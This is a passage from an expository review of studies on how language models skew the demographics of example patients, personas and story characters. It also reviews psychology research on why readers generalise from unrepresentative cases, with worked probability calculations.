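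In the British study *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and a July 2024 model that they call GPT-4-mini, each play 250 UK patients, without specifying a disease. The researchers inferred each patient's sex from the first name and found that 65% of GPT-3.5's patients and 93% of GPT-4-mini's were male. One frequently repeated name accounts for most of this skew.

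GPT-3.5 used 104 different full names, while GPT-4-mini used nine. Of GPT-4-mini's 250 patients, 232 were men, and all but three of those men were called John (186) or James (43). Neither model produced a patient under 25 or over 56, although 29% of people in England and Wales are under 25 and 24% are 60 or older. Veenhuizen and O'Malley compared the patients with the census rather than with statistics about people who are ill. Older people need more medical care, so a comparison with real clinic patients would probably show an even larger shortage of older patients.

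None of these studies tested a model released after January 2025. Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages may not hold for a chatbot that a student uses today.

### Five patients with heart failure

Suppose a student asks GPT-4 for a patient with heart failure in each of five separate chats. If each patient has a 90% chance of being a man, the chance that all five are men is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the patients were drawn at random from a population with equal numbers of men and women, the chance would be 0.5⁵, or 3%. In a class of 30 students who each did this, about 18 would see only men in the first case and about one in the second.

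How five male patients would change her beliefs depends on how she assumes they were chosen and on what she already knows. Suppose she has only a weak belief centred on an even split, the same Beta(2,2) prior as the viewer of the six fishermen. If she assumes the patients were drawn at random from people with heart failure, her belief becomes Beta(7,2), and she estimates that 78% of people with heart failure are men.

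This could affect how she diagnoses real patients. In a hypothetical clinic, half of the breathless patients are women, and 20% of each sex have heart failure. If she knew the overall rate but believed that 78% of heart-failure patients were men, she would estimate the chance of heart failure at 31% for a breathless man and 9% for a breathless woman.

Knowing the statistics would protect a reader from being misled by the examples. Someone who began with no view and had since seen 19 men and 19 women with heart failure would raise their estimate of the share of patients who are men only from 50% to 56% after seeing five more men. The examples are therefore most likely to mislead beginners, who are also most likely to need them.

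These calculations show what a student could reasonably conclude, but none of the studies surveyed students or clinicians about what they believed. Docking and colleagues leave the effect on clinical decisions to future research. The closest evidence is a pilot study by Ilic and colleagues (2022), cited by Veenhuizen and O'Malley, in which medical illustrations with a wider range of people helped viewers identify skin conditions on darker skin. This suggests that the choice of examples can affect diagnosis, but the study tested how well viewers recognised a condition, not their estimates of who has it, and it didn't use a model's examples.

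Zack and colleagues doubt that a clinician would notice the bias from individual cases. A vignette about a Black woman with sarcoidosis is realistic, so a reader who checks each vignette for medical errors will find nothing wrong with it.

### Why a model may give a prototype

Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be giving prototypical cases instead of a representative set. In the simplest version of this idea, a model asked for one patient describes the most common kind. If 61% of people who have heart attacks are men, a man is the best single guess every time, and 1,000 separate requests would produce 1,000 men.

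Sharpening, a milder effect that can lead to mode collapse, enlarges whichever share is already larger. Raising 61% and 39% to a power of about 5.7, then rescaling them to total 100%, gives 93% and 7%, which matches the split among GPT-4o's heart attack patients. But sharpening the real proportions can't explain why 88% of GPT-4's hypertension patients were men, because men make up only 49% of real patients. Either GPT-4 must have started from different proportions, or something else must have skewed its examples towards men. Krieger and colleagues point to the training text, since women have historically been under-represented in writing and data about heart disease.

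DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning may help explain the mismatch in race. Docking and colleagues read this reasoning for a random sample of 20 vignettes. Where the model chose a patient's demographic details, the reasoning included phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures for how much more prevalent.

A disease can be more prevalent in a group even when most patients don't belong to that group. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population and 3% of its members have a disease, compared with 1% of everyone else. In a population of 10,000, that is 39 patients from the group and 87 from outside it. The disease is three times as prevalent in the group, but 69% of patients don't belong to it. If a model always chose an example patient from the group because the disease is more prevalent there, 100% of its examples would come from the group, compared with 31% of actual patients.

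Docking and colleagues also suggest that reasoning could make the skew worse by bringing such associations up explicitly. Their study doesn't test this, which would require comparing the same model with and without its reasoning steps. Their sample is also small, with 20 vignettes from one model. In addition, the text a model writes before answering may not determine its answer.

### What is average and what is ideal

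Another possibility is that models favour cases that are good in some sense over cases that are common. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-4 in *Exploring Value Biases*, an early version of *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They started from psychology research showing that what comes to people's minds is a mixture of what is likely and what is desirable.

When asked for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for quantities such as hours of television a day, GPT-4 gave a first number on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 cases. This is weak evidence, because 25 of the 36 first numbers were between 2 and 4, whatever the question. For calories eaten in a day, GPT-4 gave an average of 2,400, an ideal of 2,000 and a first number of 3.7. A model that answered "about 3" to every question would be on the ideal side whenever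 the average was well above 3 and the ideal was lower than the average.

In their next test, which was better, they invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours and grades of 100 people, with the hours drawn from a distribution with an average of 45. When the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades for more hours, the first number GPT-4 offered averaged 46.7. When the prompt described it as unhealthy and gave better grades for fewer hours, that number averaged 36.5. GPT-4's estimates of the average stayed close to the truth in both cases, so the model could apparently describe the group correctly while picking an unrepresentative member.

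In the third test, which was about prototypes, GPT-4 rated short descriptions, such as one of a teacher who knows her subject but bores her class, for how average they were, how ideal they were and how well they served as an example of their category. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the example rating differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal rating. One of the three questions used for the example rating asked whether the case was a "good" example, which might have led GPT-4 to judge merit, though its answers to the other two questions were very similar.

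*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), which summarises later work by the same researchers, reports the same pull towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models. The pull was stronger in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions. In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor and tended to recommend shorter recovery times than average.

An ideal heart-failure patient could mean the healthiest one or the one who best illustrates the disease. Under the first meaning, the theory predicts mild cases and quick recoveries but doesn't predict the patient's sex. Under the second, the model might choose a man because its training text portrays the typical heart patient as a man. Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't test patients' race or sex, so their work supports the general idea that a model's example can differ from its own estimate of the average, but it doesn't explain why these patients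 are men.

### The case for classic patients

Medical teachers deliberately use classic presentations because beginners need to recognise a disease in its clearest form before they learn the exceptions. If Black women have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, making the patient a Black woman gives students a useful clue. On this view, the models' examples are like those a sensible teacher would write.

The prompts also asked for a single patient, not a representative set. One prompt used by Krieger and colleagues begins, "Compose a brief presentation of a patient presenting with", and then names the condition. A model that answers each request in a new chat has no access to its earlier patients, so it can't balance the new one against them. To match an even split over 1,000 chats, it would have to pick a man or a woman at random each time, and Jang and colleagues found that models do this poorly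 even when the prompt gives the percentages.

This defence works better for sarcoidosis than for hypertension. About half of patients with hypertension are women, so making the patient a man doesn't help a student recognise the disease. The defence also can't explain why o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Black patients so much more than GPT-4 did in response to similar requests.

When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group, the race and sex of its example patients changed little. When they told it to avoid bias, it wrote too many women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real figures were.

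A teacher can avoid the model's default patient by choosing the details. *Applications, Challenges, and Prospects of Generative Artificial Intelligence Empowering Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes instructors adjusting a patient's ethnicity, age range and weight to fit a lesson. A student revising alone is less likely to do this, because she would need to know who gets the disease before asking for an example.

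None of the vignette studies measured the skew in cases written by people, so they can't show whether a student who switched from a textbook to a chatbot would see a less representative set of patients. Textbooks and other teaching materials can be skewed too. Veenhuizen and O'Malley cite studies showing that anatomy textbooks mostly depict men and that medical images rarely show darker skin. Textbook authors can at least review all their cases together and change the twentieth patient if the first nineteen are men, but nobody sees all the patients together when students request them in separate chats.

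## Personas that make social groups look uniform

Suppose a company is making a tide and weather app for fishermen. Its designers can't have a customer in every meeting, so they write a persona named Jack, who is 67, fishes alone, distrusts his phone and wants large buttons. When they disagree about a menu, they ask whether Jack would understand it. Lazik, Katins and colleagues explain in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) that personas help designers keep users' needs in mind, and that marketers write them to describe groups of customers.

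Designers traditionally base personas on research with real users, which is slow and expensive. A language model will write ten personas from a one-sentence request. Researchers also use personas as survey respondents. They give a model a description of a person and record how it answers an opinion poll question in that role. They call a set of these invented respondents a *silicon sample*, and a company could use one to test a product before customers see it.

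A persona, unlike a character in a novel, is supposed to represent a group. If a company designs an app for fishermen around Jack, an old man with a pipe, and few of its customers resemble him, it may build the wrong app. Designers may also use a set of personas to judge how much customers differ. If all five personas are old men who dislike phones, the designers may conclude that one design will suit everybody.

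Model-written personas can use stereotyped wording, resemble one another too closely, or give answers that real members of the group wouldn't give. Each fault needs its own measure, because a set of personas can have one without the others.

### Words that mark a group

Linguists call a form *marked* if it adds something to a default form, as the plural "boats" adds an "s" to the unmarked "boat". Similarly, American writers often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) based a measure of stereotyping on this idea in *Marked Personas*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 requests such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", covering every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They collected 90 personas per combination from each model, 2,700 in total.

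They then looked for words that were significantly more common in one group's personas than in those of the default group, which was white people for race and men for gender. Suppose "heritage" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about one group and 4 times in 10,000 words about the default. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, and dividing it by its standard error of 0.52 gives a score of 4.4. A word counts as marked if it scores above 1.96. A word that appears twice in one set and once in the other scores only 0.6, because such a small difference could easily be chance. The actual method also adjusts for how common each word is overall. A word counts as marked for Asian women only if it passes this test against both white people and men.

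In GPT-4's personas, a white man has pale skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen, an Asian woman has eyes that seem to hold her ancestors' secrets, and a Middle Eastern non-binary person has hair that moves like desert sand. These descriptions are stereotyped but not insulting. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' Black and white personas with descriptions that Americans had written in response to similar requests in an earlier study. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people did. But from the list of Black stereotypes, they used only positive-sounding words, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "violent". A filter that looks for insults would miss such stereotypes.

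Fixed lists of stereotypes can mislead, though. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes in its white personas than in its Black ones. Looking for marked words doesn't require a list, but it shows only that a model describes two groups differently, and real groups do differ. To find out whether the model exaggerates those differences, researchers need to know what members of the group say about themselves.

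In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers about themselves with answers that language models gave in their place. They asked 126 Americans six questions, such as what their average day was like and which values guided their decisions. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions, telling each model to answer as someone with a given participant's characteristics. They described each participant at four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, which produced 1,512 personas across the three models. They last queried the models in May 2025, and companies have since released newer ones.

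Compared with the white personas, the Hispanic personas stood out for words such as "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "arroz" (rice), and the Asian personas for "immigrant", "expectations" and "kimchi". Racially coded words were prominent even when the model was given the full profile. The words that distinguished the real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science", "god" and "design". Those for the real Asian participants included "math" and "anime". These also sound stereotyped, but there were only 26 Asian participants, so one or two enthusiasts could make a word distinctive of the group.

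*Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, a Penn State news article about the study, describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real woman might mention one or two of these topics, but generally not all of them. This makes the persona a prototype, like the old fisherman with the beard and the pipe.

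### How alike the descriptions are

A model could avoid every stereotype and still describe the same person each time. To measure this homogeneity, researchers convert each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, and a higher average means the texts are more alike.

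Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, applied this measure to texts GPT-3.5 wrote about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They requested texts of about 30 words in 13 formats, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, and collected 500 for each format and group, or 52,000 in total. Two of the stories about African American men open with "In a world divided by prejudice", and in both the hero overcomes stereotypes through his compassion and inspires others to embrace unity.

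Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarities followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.33 would mean that a random pair of texts about African Americans was more alike than a random pair about white Americans 59% of the time. A reader who saw only a few texts would be unlikely to notice this modest difference. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, or 51% of the time by the same calculation.

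The wording of the requests might explain part of the racial difference. Writers seldom call anyone a "white American man", so the model may have had no stock story to draw on, whereas "African American man" may have prompted familiar stories about prejudice. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the texts with human writing, so their results show that the model made some groups look more uniform than others, but not that it made any group look more uniform than it really is.

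Venkit and colleagues' data allow that second comparison. The table gives their diversity scores for personas the models wrote knowing only a person's race, and for the participants' own answers. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Group | Models' personas | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| African American or Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.19 | 1.97 |
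| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

The participants' answers were about equally varied in every group. The models' white personas came fairly close to that level of variety, but their Asian and Native American personas varied much less within each group.

The scores are too high to come from the published formula as written. The formula defines diversity as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity, and for a set of more than 20 texts that average can't be much above 1, because the vectors representing that many texts can't all point away from one another. Perhaps the researchers doubled the average. If they treated every group the same way, the comparison between groups still holds.

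Part of the gap between models and people is also expected, because the participants had different ages, jobs and families, and a model given only someone's race has none of this information. Giving the models the full profile closed about a third of the gap, raising the score for all groups together from 1.62 to 1.71, compared with 1.91 for the participants.

### Speaking as a member of a group

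*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares personas' answers with people's answers for 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The 3,200 human participants included members of each group and outsiders who imagined how a member would answer. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of a member. *Misportrayal* means that a model's answers are closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

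When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its response mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person has no particular reason to bring up eyesight when discussing immigration, though a sighted person pretending to be blind might well do so.

Wang and colleagues compared answers from four models using six measures of closeness, giving 24 comparisons per question. When they asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. They also asked two questions that were not about identity but to which it was relevant, including one about immigration. On these, most comparisons again showed misportrayal for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but not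 for white people. They found no misportrayal effect in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. The comparisons are not all independent, because the six measures use the same answers.

The researchers suspect the cause is the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text mentions that somebody is blind, the writer is often someone else. A model that speaks as "a blind person" would therefore draw largely on what others say about blind people. This explanation fits one of their tests, in which replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, though they still didn't fully match.

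They also report *flattening*, meaning that a model's answers vary less than those of the group's real members. Their measures include the average distance between answers and the number of different answers.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) argue in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that models may flatten groups because the most common answer is the safest guess. If 60% of a group hold view A and 40% hold view B, a model that always answers A will agree with a random member 60% of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So the model that represents the group better is less accurate about individuals. When Li, Li and Qiu asked GPT-4 and several Llama models about abortion and unauthorized immigration, the models under-represented minority opinions. A model's accuracy for broad groups also did not carry over to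 narrower ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the scoring rule that developers use in pre-training, but that rule doesn't reward a model for always choosing the most common answer. It scores the model by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If word A comes next 60% of the time, the model scores best by giving A a probability of 60%. A model that was certain of A would receive an unlimited penalty whenever a different word appeared. The pressure towards the most common answer more likely comes from post-training or from settings that favour likely words, which can also cause mode collapse.

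### More detail and a Democratic sweep

A representative silicon sample can become skewed as a model adds detail. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with personas that gave only features such as age, sex, race and state. They sampled 1,000 for each US state from census data, so that combinations of these features would be about as common as in the real population. They then made three versions with increasing detail. The first added facts such as income and occupation, the second also added subjective details such as politics and hobbies, and for the third a model wrote a free-form description of each person.

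In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the details of each persona and then cast that persona's vote in a simulation of the 2024 presidential election. The personas with the least model-written detail came closest to the real result. The more the model had written, the more the vote shifted towards the Democrats. With free-form descriptions, they won every state, though they lost 31 of the 50 in the real election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted in the same direction, even though the model's training data presumably included those results.

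Because the census features were the same, the shift must have come from the added details or from how the model interpreted them. Li and colleagues also had models vote as personas written by other models and found that the problem wasn't specific to one model.

Always choosing the most likely details can't fully explain a Democratic sweep. If a model made every persona a typical voter for their state, it would exaggerate each state's majority, making Republican states more Republican. Something must also favour the Democrats. Li and colleagues found that the personas became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. Perhaps the models associate the kind of person they tend to describe with Democratic voters, but the election results alone don't show this.

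The added details also affected answers about everyday choices. The more detailed personas were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without eco-friendly features, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. A carmaker could therefore get a different forecast of demand by asking for richer descriptions of the same customers. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they couldn't say which version of the personas was most accurate.

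### Unequal roles in stories

The persona requests above all specified a race or another characteristic. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues left out race and gender to see which characters the models chose. They asked five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, for short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. Across 500,000 stories, they inferred the characters' gender mainly from pronouns and their race from names. A request for a story about "an American doctor" refers to a real population, unlike a request for just any story, so the characters can be compared with a base rate.

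When the request didn't involve one character having power over another, between 71% and 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and the type of story. In the typical model, the white share of characters was 1.25 to 1.34 times the white share of the US population. In stories about work, characters with Middle Eastern or North African names appeared at 0.22 times that group's share of the population. The comparison is rough, because doctors and other workers don't have the same racial make-up as the whole country, and a name is only a clue to someone's race.

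Other requests involved a stronger and a weaker position, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. For these, Shieh and colleagues calculated a *subordination ratio*, a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a larger share of the weaker roles. For Asian women, it was 3.75 in stories about work and 0.45 in stories about school. A count of how often Asian women appeared would not show this difference, so a reader could see a realistic number of them and still get the impression that they usually excel at school and need help at work.

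### What readers notice

Lazik and colleagues tested whether people can recognize model-written personas. Ten people with experience in human–computer interaction each wrote one persona, and GPT-4o wrote another ten. Then 54 people recruited online read all 20 in random order and rated how far they agreed that each was human-written, AI-generated, believable or stereotypical, among other qualities.

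The human-written personas were aged 10 to 72 and included a schoolchild, a firefighter, a gardener and several retirees. GPT-4o's were all between 27 and 50 and had white-collar jobs, such as software engineer, data analyst or sales manager. It had written five men and five women, so someone checking only gender would have found nothing wrong. The human set wasn't representative either, since seven of the ten personas were men and the average age was 51.

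On average, participants rated the human-written personas higher for seeming human-written and GPT-4o's higher for seeming AI-generated. The effects were medium, and some participants guessed wrong about individual personas. Participants also rated GPT-4o's personas as more stereotypical, but clearer, more consistent, more positive and more informative. Believability ratings did not differ significantly.

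This probably overstates how often people would notice stereotypes in ordinary use. Participants knew that some personas were AI-generated and were looking for signs of it. They also judged who had written each persona before rating how stereotypical it was, so those who had decided a machine wrote it may have been quicker to see a stereotype. An earlier study by Salminen and colleagues, which Lazik and colleagues cite, found that people did not perceive AI-generated personas as stereotypical.

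Recognizing a stereotype also requires some knowledge of the group. Descriptions of people with Down syndrome often portray them as cheerful and affectionate, and a reader who has never met anyone with the condition may not realize that this is a stereotype. For *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about a system that generates such personas, and found that it was hard to define what counts as a stereotype. They also built a program to flag stereotypes automatically. It scored 99% on those about Down syndrome, but the test included only 34 of them, and GPT-4 had generated most of the study's examples from 30 seed sentences. The program might do much worse on stereotypes that the examples don't cover.

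Readers who notice a stereotype may still generalize from it. One of Lazik and colleagues' participants correctly guessed that AI had written a persona of a young IT worker who builds computers and plays games, and called it "Very common in real life, but also a very common stereotype".

The viewer of the six bearded fishermen could do the same. If she notices that the pictures look stereotyped, she has a reason to stop treating them as random draws. Her estimate should then fall from 80% to 50% if she decides the source would show beards regardless of the truth, but only to 69% if, like the participant, she thinks the stereotype describes the most common kind of man.

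In principle, merely suspecting the source could protect her. Suppose she starts out thinking the source is equally likely to draw men at random or to show bearded men regardless of how common they are. Six bearded men out of six are 12 times as likely from the second kind of source, so her estimate should be only 52%. But this requires her to keep the source in mind. A month later, a designer might remember that Jack distrusts his phone but forget that a model made him up. And people have generalized from a case even after being warned that it was unusual, as the next section describes.

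None of these studies measured whether reading personas or stories changed anyone's beliefs about a group. Lazik and colleagues asked about the personas, not the people they were meant to represent, and Shieh and colleagues say they didn't directly examine people's exposure to the stories. Lee and colleagues cite psychological research in which seeing a group as more varied reduced prejudice and discrimination, so a change in how varied a group seems could affect how people treat it. But that research predates chatbots, so it can't show whether a model's texts cause such a change.

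To test this directly, researchers could give one group of readers five similar personas of fishermen, a second group five varied ones, and a third group the similar ones with an explanation of how a model produced them. A fourth group would read no personas. Everyone would then estimate what percentage of fishermen distrust their phones and how likely two randomly chosen fishermen are to differ on this. If the explanation brought readers' estimates closer to those of the fourth group, that would suggest that what readers assume about the source affects how much they generalize. Uniform pictures of ethnic groups raise the same question, and a later section covers experiments in which people estimated percentages after viewing pictures.

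## Cases that readers were told were unusual

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people generalize from a case even when someone has just told them that it is unusual.

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, 1980). In the first, participants read a magazine story that portrayed a woman who had been on welfare for many years as irresponsible and her home as squalid. Some also read figures on how long people usually stay on welfare, which made her long stay look ordinary in one version and very unusual in another. Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, reports that the story made people's attitudes to welfare less positive whether they had been told she was typical or atypical.

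In the second experiment, participants watched a videotaped interview with a man they believed to be a prison guard. He spoke about prisoners with sympathy in one version and with contempt in the other. The researchers told some participants that he was typical of the guards at his prison, others that he was very unusual, and a third group nothing about how typical he was. Participants then gave their opinions of prison guards in general. Those who had seen the humane guard thought better of guards than those who had seen the cruel one, and telling participants that he was unusual made little difference.

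The guard is the more convincing case because the warning about him concerned how he treated prisoners, which was what participants then had to judge. A reader who learns that most people leave welfare quickly knows that the woman's long stay is unusual, but could still think that she resembles other recipients in every other way.

Some change of opinion would be reasonable even after the warning. Suppose guards could be scored for cruelty, and a participant expected an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. She would expect a guard crueller than 95% of his colleagues to score about 66. If the man in the video seemed to score about 80, she should raise her estimate of the average to about 64. If she had heard that he was an average guard, she should have raised it to 80. So the warning should have cut the effect by about half.

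American readers may also have known the welfare story. Nieman Reports' *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment* describes the "welfare queen" as a script, a familiar sequence of events with set roles, in which most welfare recipients are women. The largest single group on welfare was actually children. A story that fits such a script could worsen a reader's opinion by reminding her of something she half believed, without her reasoning about how the case was picked.

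### Printing the statistic next to the case

An experiment by Nisbett and Borgida (1975) suggests that readers may not use the base rate even when they are given it. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) describes the experiment. Students heard about a study in which people overheard someone having what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. The students had to predict whether a particular person in the study would quickly go to help. Learning that most people had never helped, or had helped only after a long delay, did not change their predictions. Other students learned about two apparently nice people who hadn't helped. These students did generalize, concluding that helping was harder than they had thought.

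Communication researchers study the same problem in news articles, which often combine a statistic with a few personal stories. They call these stories *exemplars* and their use *exemplification*. In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports*, Gibson and Zillmann (1994) gave people a magazine report about carjacking. The victims escaped with minor injuries in some versions and died in others. The report also stated how often each outcome occurred, with exact figures in some versions and vague wording in others. Readers who had seen the fatal cases gave higher estimates of how often victims die.

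Reading about two deaths should hardly change a reader's estimate of how often carjackings are fatal if she also has a good statistic. If 10 of 1,000 recorded carjackings were fatal, and she counted two fatal cases from an article as two more randomly chosen carjackings, her estimate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Readers whose estimates change much more than that must be giving the statistic too little weight, or have forgotten it by the time they answer.

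Bigsby, Bigman and Gonzalez (2019) pooled 26 results from 5,480 people and found that messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages with only base rates or without exemplars. The average effect was 0.26, which is small to moderate by the usual standards. They also noted that critics have found little evidence for many of the theory's other predictions. Persuasion isn't the same as a belief about frequency, since an article about a fatal carjacking could persuade someone to lock her doors without changing her estimate of how many victims die.

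A later meta-analysis separated these outcomes. The effects seemed largest for judgments about the world, such as estimates of frequency or public opinion, which are the beliefs that matter most here. However, the effects were less robust once the researchers accounted for the many experiments that take several measurements from the same people.

Other research seems to contradict these results. Allen et al. combined 15 investigations and found that statistics were more persuasive than narrative examples, but the difference (a correlation of 0.101) explained only about 1% of the variation in how persuaded people were. A more recent meta-analysis of 14 studies found that stories had a stronger effect than other messages on attitudes and intentions, immediately and after a delay, but not on beliefs. So people may react strongly to a story about one welfare recipient and still not change their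 view of how many recipients are like her.

Exemplars also have less effect on readers who already hold firm views, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. A 2016 study in China used news about clashes between street vendors and chengguan, the officers who enforce city regulations. The researchers found a weaker effect within groups, which faded over time, but not the usual difference between groups who had read different exemplars. Readers' initial beliefs were the only consistent predictor of their later beliefs.

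Readers' estimates of public opinion can also change because they expect an example to influence other people. Scherr, Müller and Fast, in *Do third-person perceptions amplify exemplification effects?*, showed participants a website on which a single user had commented on a university course. They were interested in *third-person perception*, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which could amplify the comment's effect, particularly on judgments of public opinion. A student might know that one complaint is weak evidence about the course, but expect other students to believe it. She would then be right to expect them to think less of the course, and she wouldn't have generalized from the complaint.

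### When people don't know what was left out

The cases in the guard and carjacking experiments were vivid as well as badly chosen. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) removed the vividness by using coloured balls. They gave each of 186 students in Valencia a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls. The urn contained 10, 40 or 60 red balls, with equal probability, and the student had to guess which. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball but only 10% of the blue ones. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned 10 euros.

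This rule makes any urn look much redder than it is. On average, 50 draws from an urn with 40 red balls give 20 red and 30 blue. The student sees all 20 red balls and about three of the blue ones, so 87% of the balls she sees are red. Even with only 10 red balls in the urn, slightly more than half of what she sees is red.

The researchers varied only what the students knew about the selection. The table shows how often the students guessed 60, the highest option. The right answer was 60 about a third of the time.

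| What students knew | Guesses of 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for showing balls | 31.3% |
| That some of the five draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

Students who knew the rule did well, because they saw every red ball and knew that each round had five draws, so they could simply count. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden did almost as badly as those who knew nothing about it, and López-Pérez and colleagues conclude that warning people about a possible bias isn't enough. Around 60% of the guesses in these two groups were what someone would choose if she treated the visible balls as a random sample. The researchers call this rule of thumb "What You See Is All There Is", a phrase from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

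The students had a further clue, because they knew that no urn held more than 60 red balls, yet many saw almost nothing but red. In 23 random draws from an urn with 60 red balls, 20 or more would be red only about once in 200 times. The students still grew more confident over the rounds, and those who knew only that some draws were hidden were as confident as those who knew the rule. A background in statistics didn't help. The most reflective students applied the rule of thumb more consistently, which made their guesses worse.

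Treating the balls as a random sample isn't necessarily irrational. A student who knows that some draws are missing, but not whether red or blue ones are more likely to be missing, can't tell which way to correct. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people may well notice the problem but set it aside because they don't know how to deal with it.

People take account of how examples were selected when they can see how the selection works. In two experiments published in 2009, participants learned that some animals had an unfamiliar property. They expected many other animals to have it too if these had been chosen for their species and then turned out to have the property, but generalized very narrowly if these had been chosen because they had it. Nisbett and colleagues similarly argue that people reason statistically more often when the sampling process and the role of chance are clear.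 They point out that a grandfather with nine grandsons and no granddaughters sounds sensible when he says "I can't understand it", but would sound odd if he had only three grandsons.

A person who asks a chatbot to describe a fisherman in six separate chats is in much the same position as the students who didn't know about the hidden draws. She sees six old men with beards and none of the other fishermen the model could have described. A notice that the answers come from AI, or may contain mistakes, puts her in the position of the students who knew something was missing, but she can't learn from it whether the model gives too many beards or too few.

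### Three explanations when the source is a model

The first explanation for all these results is that some cases come to mind easily. In *Exemplification effects*, Spence, Lachlan and colleagues summarise exemplification theory as the claim that people rely on concrete and emotionally arousing parts of a message because they can recall them quickly. A reader estimating how often carjacking victims die remembers a dead driver before she remembers a percentage. The second explanation is selection neglect, in which people treat whatever they see as a random sample. The third is that readers assume the journalist chose someone whose story represents a wider problem. Reporters often do this, so a reader who trusts the newspaper has some reason to generalise.

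These explanations make different predictions about what happens when readers learn that a model wrote the example.

| Why beliefs move | Readers learn only that a model wrote the example | Readers also learn exactly how the model's examples are skewed |
|---|---|---|
| The case comes to mind easily | Little change | Little change while the case is fresh |
| Readers ignore the selection | Little change | The effect mostly disappears |
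| Readers think someone chose a telling case | The effect shrinks, unless they trust the model to choose well | The effect mostly disappears |

The guard experiment counts against the third explanation, at least for that case, because participants who believed the guard was very unusual couldn't also believe that the researchers had picked him as typical. They might still have trusted the researchers to show them only an interview that was relevant to the questions that followed. Trust in whoever chose the material is harder to apply to the balls, because a computer drew them at random and participants had money at stake. Ease of recall doesn't explain the guesses about the balls well either, since both groups that guessed poorly had seen the same kinds of samples as the group that guessed well. Selection neglect fits the balls best, and ease of recall seems the better explanation for the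 guard and the carjackings. More than one of these processes could be at work when someone reads a chatbot's example.

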